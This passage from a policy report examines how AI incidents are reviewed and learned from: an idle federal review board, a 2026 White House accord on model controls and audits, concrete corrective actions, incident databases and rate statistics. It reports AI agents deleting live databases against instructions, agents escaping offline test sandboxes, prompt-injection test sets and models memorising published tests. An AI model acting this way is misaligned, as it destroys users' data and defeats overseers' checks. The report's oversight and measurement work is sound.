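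The board was easy to empty because only an executive order had created it. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) had argued a year earlier that such a body needed protection from changes of government. The department had drafted a bill to write the board into law, but Congress had not passed one. The administration left the order in force while it repealed others on cybersecurity. In September 2025 the board still existed on paper, but the administration had appointed nobody to it.

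A law might have helped the CSRB less than its supporters hoped. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* compares it with the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that Congress created. The president fired that agency's Democratic members within weeks of taking office, which left it without a quorum. Its legal status preserved the office, and its staff or one remaining member could still publish a report on a project already under way, but the agency could not issue one as a board. Besides legal status, a review body for AI would need permanent staff and a way to keep operating when seats are empty.

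No other body has clearly taken over the review board's job. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that had supported the board, announced a new advisory framework in July 2026. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the framework's purpose as sharing information and coordinating with industry, which is different from investigating a failure and publishing the causes. CISA helped write October's voluntary guidance on AI incidents, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found the agency absent from public discussion of the government's main AI group.

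Greene regrets tying the board so closely to CISA. During Salt Typhoon, companies worried that anything they told CISA while asking for help would reach the board. A future AI review body should therefore be separate from whichever agency developers call in an emergency. Greene also suggests that its staff track earlier recommendations between reviews, as the NTSB's staff do.

### The White House Accord

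On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including unintended hacking. An internal team should check that these controls work, an external auditor should assess them independently, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved.

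The accord also makes the internal team and the board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. This adds to the state reporting laws, which concentrate on telling the government about an incident. The rest of the accord is weaker.

| Test | What the accord provides | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Four layers of control, with responsibility for fixing problems | Covers the right steps, but leaves the details to each company |
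| Dates | Safety team, external auditor and a roadmap for controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Clear for setting things up; no deadline for fixing what the auditors find |
| Auditors | Independent of the company, and report to a board committee | Each company hires its own, and nothing says when the audit must finish |
| Consequences of default | None stated | Bad publicity and the president's displeasure |
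| Survival after this administration | Signatories say it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law | No law yet requires any of it |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on the dates with the government's AI task force in early December, two months after the signing. The companies also said they would aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January.

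Trump called the accord morally binding, but safety advocates told The News International that this was not the same as enforceable (*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore meet every deadline with a small team, a narrow audit and standards it already satisfied.

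Still, INPO was voluntary too, and it began within a year of Three Mile Island, while Congress took almost 40 years to require automatic braking on trains. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could grow into something like INPO's if the companies compared their results. The accord might survive a change of government better than the review board did, because a new president can't dismiss the companies' safety teams. But a new president could stop asking about them, and the companies could then cut them back without breaking any law.

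The audits will be the best early test of whether findings lead to lasting changes. If an auditor finds that a developer's agents can still reach the internet from a test that should be offline, the fix needs a deadline and a second visit to check it. At present the auditor reports the finding to the board committee, and outsiders may never learn whether the developer fixed the problem.

### A fix that someone can check

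A corrective action is a specific change, with an owner and a deadline, meant to stop an incident from recurring. Suppose a small software company reads about the PocketOS deletion and finds that its own coding agents can reach an access key with similarly excessive permissions. It could promise to strengthen safeguards, or it could write down the following.

| | "We will strengthen safeguards" | Corrective action |
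|---|---|---|
| Change | Unclear | No key that an agent can reach has permission to delete live data or backups; deletion needs a separate key, kept where agents can't read it |
| Owner | Nobody in particular | The head of infrastructure, by name; whoever takes over the job takes over the action |
| Deadline | None | 15 January 2027; agents lose access to live systems until then |
| Test of success | None | On a full copy of the live system, a tester tries to delete the database and the backups with every key an agent can reach, by every route the host offers; every attempt fails |
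| Recheck | None | 15 July 2027, by someone outside the infrastructure team, and after any change of host, agent or key system |

The test uses the keys directly instead of asking an agent to delete something, because an agent might refuse and leave the barrier untested. Trying every route matters because Railway's delay originally covered only one.

This test is useful because the company can fail it. If one key still works on 15 January, the head of infrastructure can't report the action as finished, and the agents stay locked out. If the action were only to "strengthen safeguards", almost anything the company did would count, including an email asking staff to be careful.

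An action like this takes perhaps a week of an engineer's time, and a company doesn't have time for one after every odd event. That is a reason to write fewer actions, starting with the causes that could produce other incidents. Three actions with owners would probably achieve more than forty vague promises, even if the longer list looked more thorough.

### Fixes that don't rely on memory

Some fixes keep working after everyone has forgotten why they exist, while others stop as soon as people get busy. Workplace safety specialists have long ranked precautions in a similar way, preferring to remove a danger than to warn people about it. For an agent that might delete live data, the order from least to most dependent on memory is roughly this:

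1. Remove the route. The agent works on a separate copy and has no connection to the live data. Nobody has to remember anything until engineers next rebuild the system.
2. Block the action. The agent can reach the data, but its keys can't delete anything. Whoever issues a new key has to give it the right permissions.
3. Make the harm reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay works for every customer without any setting up, but somebody has to notice the loss in time.
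4. Ask for approval. Replit warns users before a change that could destroy data. The user has to read the warning properly every time.
5. Write a rule. Staff have to learn it, recall it at the right moment and teach it to newcomers.
6. Ask for care. A notice to staff belongs here, and so does a line in an agent's instructions, such as those that failed to protect Jason Lemkin's database.

Suppose a company's agents propose 500 harmful deletions a year, and the person who approves them catches 99%. Five get through. If a year of mostly harmless warnings makes that person less attentive and the catch rate falls to 95%, 25 get through. An access key that can't delete anything stops all 500, no matter how busy the approver is.

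The fixes at the bottom of the list are still useful because a manager can send a warning within hours, while engineers need weeks to separate two databases. But it is a mistake to close the action once the warning has gone out. United's notice to its pilots in 1974 was a sensible immediate step, but the chart and the wording of the clearance did not change.

Strong fixes can disappear too. An engineer who finds that a key lacks permission to delete data may think this is a mistake and add the permission, especially if the restriction is holding up an urgent job. The company can guard against this by recording the reason for the restriction next to the setting and running the deletion test automatically before each software release. If someone has restored the permission, the test blocks the release, even if no one still at the company knows about the PocketOS incident.

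## Keeping a shared record and checking whether failures recur

A company that runs its deletion test before every release will notice if its own safeguard disappears, but it needs a shared record to learn that the same failure has hit another company. Several public records of AI incidents exist, and they are good for looking up past cases. But most draw on the news, so their totals depend on what journalists covered and what editors had time to enter. Changes in those totals are therefore weak evidence about how often AI agents fail.

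### How the main records work

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether to accept it. Editors also decide by hand whether a report describes an incident already in the database, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025). In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, slides for a US government workshop in May, McGregor (2026) credited one person, Daniel Atherton, as the editing team for a collection of 6,173 reports.

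With so few people involved, the editors' choices affect the data. Atherton (2026) explains that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, some of them from working through older reporting. The batch included a cluster of reports from Kosovo, so the quarterly totals would appear to show a sudden outbreak of failures there. In *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), one prolific submitter describes stopping the search for articles about an incident when new ones add nothing or time runs out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it got.

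The AI Incident Database says it needs steady funding as well as project grants, and it has launched a one-year trial partnership with AI safety and compliance organisations. Partners get early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. Nothing suggests that partners influence which incidents are included, but companies that sell help with AI risk have an interest in how the database describes that risk.

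The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and everything else. They label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. The same page gives the daily yield as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The monitor has about 18,900 entries, more than ten times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database.

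Much of that difference comes from duplicates and loosely related stories. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days and is likely to record later ones as a separate event. This works poorly for near-misses, because the cause often emerges weeks afterwards. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

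The AIAAIC repository depends on human editors and accepts submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes events that only potentially cause harm, so near-misses qualify. But the event must have become public, so the repository excludes anything a company keeps to itself. Richards and colleagues put the repository's size in the hundreds of incidents in 2025.

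MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes the MIT tracker as a classification of 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The tracker therefore can't include anything the database missed, and a trend that appears in both counts as only one piece of evidence. Language models classify the incidents because human review becomes impractical as reports accumulate, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The models' severity ratings sometimes differed widely from people's, and AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* advises treating the resulting trends as illustrative.

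Relying on the news also affects which harms are visible. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) looked for harms to American workers in the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database. In the monitor, they were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had attracted heavy coverage. In the AI Incident Database, a search for "compensation" returned 33 incidents, only 11 of which concerned labour. A policymaker using either record could conclude that AI mainly threatens actors. Similarly, a policymaker could wrongly conclude that AI agents mainly delete databases, because founders who lose company data have every reason to complain in public.

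### Five harmless failures out of 92

*The Agent Incident Registry* tries to correct some of this. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and academic research as well as the press. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Every record has a supporting quotation from a source. The compilers set aside another 52 leads whose sources they couldn't retrieve.

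The registry has separate codes for whether anyone suffered a real consequence, whether the agent itself acted, and how the event came to light. This distinguishes a researcher's proof that an agent could leak data from a case in which an agent actually leaked it.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
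| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The compilers warn against using these numbers to calculate failure rates or rank companies. Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but that share mostly reflects how many research findings the registry includes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 75 came from one security researcher's website. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share of that group involving real harm from 24% to 40%. The compilers also work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so nobody knows how often two people working independently would agree.

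Only five of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker were harmless. If agents fail harmlessly more often than harmfully, as one would expect when some safeguards work, then the registry is missing most of these near-misses. That expectation seems reasonable, since few of the tens of thousands of odd episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating in September can have hurt anybody. The registry's compilers also note that people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

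There are other explanations, and some of them are partly right:

- The test for real harm is low. Replit's deletion passes it, although Jason Lemkin recovered the data. Some of the 87 harmful failures could therefore count as near-misses, because something much worse almost happened.
- A harmless failure that a researcher discovers may go into one of the research categories. Those contain 280 harmless records, though most of them seem to concern weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.
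- Of the 92 failures, 44 involved physical autonomous systems, and 43 of those did harm. A machine that nearly hits something makes a much weaker story than one that does.
- Some agents have no safeguard between them and live data, so their mistakes do harm straight away.

Excluding the physical systems tests the third explanation. Of the 38 remaining cases, in which a generative AI agent acted without an attacker, four were harmless. That raises the harmless share from 5% to about 11%, which is still very low. People not disclosing near-misses probably explains most of the gap, but the registry can't show how many are missing. Its sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random, so finding the same event twice is little help in estimating how many events nobody disclosed.

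### What happens when a compulsory record exists

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. This gives researchers a fairly complete list of events and a measure of exposure, which is rare in AI. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* to test how much researchers can learn from a record based on news.

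Researchers gave each month between January 2019 and February 2025 one of six labels, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". They did this once using self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database and again using California's collision reports. The two sets of labels matched in 15.3% of the months.

Some of those matches would happen by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

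kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Based on how often each source led to each label, Abraham and colleagues expected 9.7% of months to match by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The label from the news-based record was almost no help in predicting the label from the official one.

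The figure is a little harsher than it should be. In 46 of the 85 months in the comparison, the database contained no incident, so those months got the label "no evidenced occurrence". California had at least one collision every month and never got that label, so those months couldn't match. In the other 39 months there were 13 matches, against roughly eight expected by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.15, which is still poor. (The study's stated dates also span only 74 months, another reason not to rely on the third decimal place.)

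The database also missed three of the five abrupt shifts that a change-detection method found in California's collisions. Those three, in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, probably reflect the pandemic and the troubles of Cruise, a robotaxi operator that later left the market.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better than a formula by reading the reports and using what they know about the industry. Using only the AI Incident Database, they picked out Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and the accident that led to its exit in 2023. But they already knew this history, so a fairer test would have experts do the same for an industry they hadn't followed, then compare their answers with official data.

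Such judgements can spread quickly. A post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian ran a headline attributing the finding to a study.

### Counting the runs as well as the failures

The mileage data helped because a count of incidents means little without knowing how much use or exposure produced them. During the four years for which Abraham and colleagues had mileage, the database's incident counts were flat while the cars drove more. Incidents per million miles seemed to decline, but by so little that it could have been chance.

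The number of reports depends on both how many events occur and what share of them people report. If reports about AI agents rise from 200 one year to 300 the next, there may have been more events, a larger share reported, or both.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 300 |
| Agent runs | 1 million | 3 million |
| Reports per million runs | 200 | 100 |
| Share of events reported | 10% | 20% |
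| True events | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| True events per million runs | 2,000 | 500 |

The true incident rate fell by three quarters, although a newspaper could accurately write that reported incidents had gone up by half. Agents ran three times as often, so reports per million runs fell by half. People also became twice as likely to report what they saw, which means the true rate fell by half again.

The same 200 and 300 reports could also occur with the opposite trend. If the share of events reported had fallen from 20% to 5%, perhaps because staff had become afraid to speak up, the true number of events would have risen from 1,000 in the first year to 6,000 in the second, and the true rate would have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 per million runs. Judging whether agents are getting safer requires the number of reports, the share of events reported and the number of runs, but the public usually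 has only the first.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations in 2024, and 12 million in 2025, in which they sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged the person, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The rate of harmful conversations therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, which suggests that chatbots improved, but the number rose by two thirds, so many more people got a bad answer.

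The estimate is rough because it applies figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their inputs, their model assigned a weight of only 59% to the conclusion that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and 32% to the data being too uncertain to classify.

AI agents also have no obvious equivalent of the mile for measuring incident rates. One run may last two minutes and another several days, so a company could halve its incidents per run by splitting long jobs in two. The best unit depends on the danger. It might be commands that change or delete something for data loss, and hours spent in a sandbox for escapes.

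The incident rate from Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests depends heavily on how it is calculated. The search found three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. One case involved four separate runs, so counting affected runs instead gives at least six, or about one in 23,500. The rate also depends on which runs are included, because an agent could reach the internet only if the test environment had a faulty connection. If one run in a hundred had that fault, the rate among runs where an escape was possible would be a hundred times higher.

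### What companies say afterwards

Even an accurate rate wouldn't show whether anyone had learned from a particular incident. To judge that, readers need to know what the company did next, which the record rarely includes.

Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as it stood in March 2025. Since 2023 its editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as containing a response from the company responsible. Only five of the 163 were official statements that a company had volunteered. Some of the rest were comments that journalists or regulators had extracted from companies, which often blamed a customer or supplier. Many others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. In the five official statements, the companies promised to learn but didn't explain what they had learned or would change.

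The study found that incidents drew responses less often when it was clear whom to blame. Incidents in which the same organisation had built and run the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a response. Those with no known developer or operator made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with a response. Most of these cases involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents, police and politicians all reacted. People had no company to complain to, so they went to their legislators, and the state committed to drafting new laws.

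A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its Tay chatbot posted racist messages to the public, but when one of its products harmed an organisation, it began an official inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and their study covers only 48 incidents. It also predates the long accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, so companies' habits may have changed.

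The database's original plan relied on companies and governments contributing records. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that after eight years this had not happened as hoped, and advised governments to begin with security incidents, which companies are already used to sharing. That is probably the easiest place to start. But a record limited to attacks on AI systems would omit cases where agents delete data or leave a test environment on their own, so it would need to expand fairly soon.

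### Better signs of learning

Four other measures are better indicators of learning than a total. A company under pressure to look good can manipulate all of them, so it matters who calculates them.

**Repeats of a known failure** are the most direct sign that a lesson didn't last or didn't spread, as when PocketOS lost its database nine months after Replit's customer did. The AI Incident Database calls an incident a "variant" if it shares its causes and harms with one already listed, but someone still has to notice the resemblance. Russo and colleagues built software that ranks old incidents by how closely their text resembles a new report, and it did much better when it was given the full description as well as the headline. Such a tool would save editors time, but finding a shared cause takes an investigation. The software compares wording, so it would easily match two deleted databases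 but could miss the link between a model that breaks out of a hacking exercise and one that submits real visa applications.

A company can make repeats disappear from its count by defining each failure very narrowly. If it records a failure as "deleted a storage volume through Railway", it may never count a repeat, even if its AI deletes live data without permission every month. An outsider should therefore write the definition before anyone starts counting. The share of incidents that are repeats can also mislead. If repeats fall from 24 out of 60 incidents to 14 out of 20, the share rises from 40% to 70% even though the company has improved. Repeats per million runs would show the improvement, provided the monitoring stays the same.

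A period without repeats can be weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose a failure used to occur once in every 10,000 runs, and after a fix the company completes 10,000 runs without seeing it. If the fix had done nothing, there would still be a 37% chance of that result. It takes about 30,000 clean runs to bring the chance down to 5%. For rare failures that may take months, and a company that has weakened its monitors will get a clean record much sooner because it misses failures that still occur.

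**Time to fix** shows whether findings lead to changes. The easiest way to understate it is to send staff a warning and close the case. Measuring from a later event also understates it. Railway's fix took days measured from the PocketOS loss, but about two weeks longer measured from an earlier customer's data loss by the same route. Leaving unfinished work out of the average can understate the time even more. If a company fixes five problems in two days each and leaves five others open for 200 days, its average for completed fixes is two days. Time to fix should be measured from the first known event until somebody has tested the fix, and the published figure should include the age of every open case.

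**The spread of a fix to other companies** is the part of incident learning that failed before TWA Flight 514 crashed. It should be measured as a share of all companies exposed to the same failure, not just those that received a warning. Companies can game this measure by saying that they have already dealt with the problem, or that it doesn't apply to them. For some failures, an outsider can check. A researcher could open an account with each of 20 cloud hosts, store some dummy data, delete it with an ordinary access key and see whether it can be recovered. If three hosts passed before the PocketOS incident and 12 passed a year later, the fix would have spread. This wouldn't prove that the incident caused the change, but customers would be safer either way. Failures inside a developer's training systems are much harder to check from outside, and would need an inspector with access.

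**Turning old incidents into tests for new models** would help most with AI agents, because developers replace models so quickly. Anthropic did this with one of its break-ins and found that newer models took the harmful action less often. Existing test collections don't do this well. *The Agent Incident Registry* examined one called InjecAgent, which contains 1,054 cases. In every case an attacker has hidden an instruction in something the agent reads, and the cases cover only three of the 12 kinds of system in the registry. A model could pass all of them and still delete a customer's database when no attacker is involved.

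A test based on the Replit deletion would need a realistic database, an instruction not to change anything, a confusing error and enough access to do damage. A developer can easily train a model to pass the published version, but the model may have learned only to leave databases alone when it sees that particular error. An outside tester should therefore keep some versions private and change the details each time, for example by replacing the database with a mailbox or a payroll file. If the model passes the published test but fails the private ones, it has memorised the incident, and the failure is likely to recur in another form.
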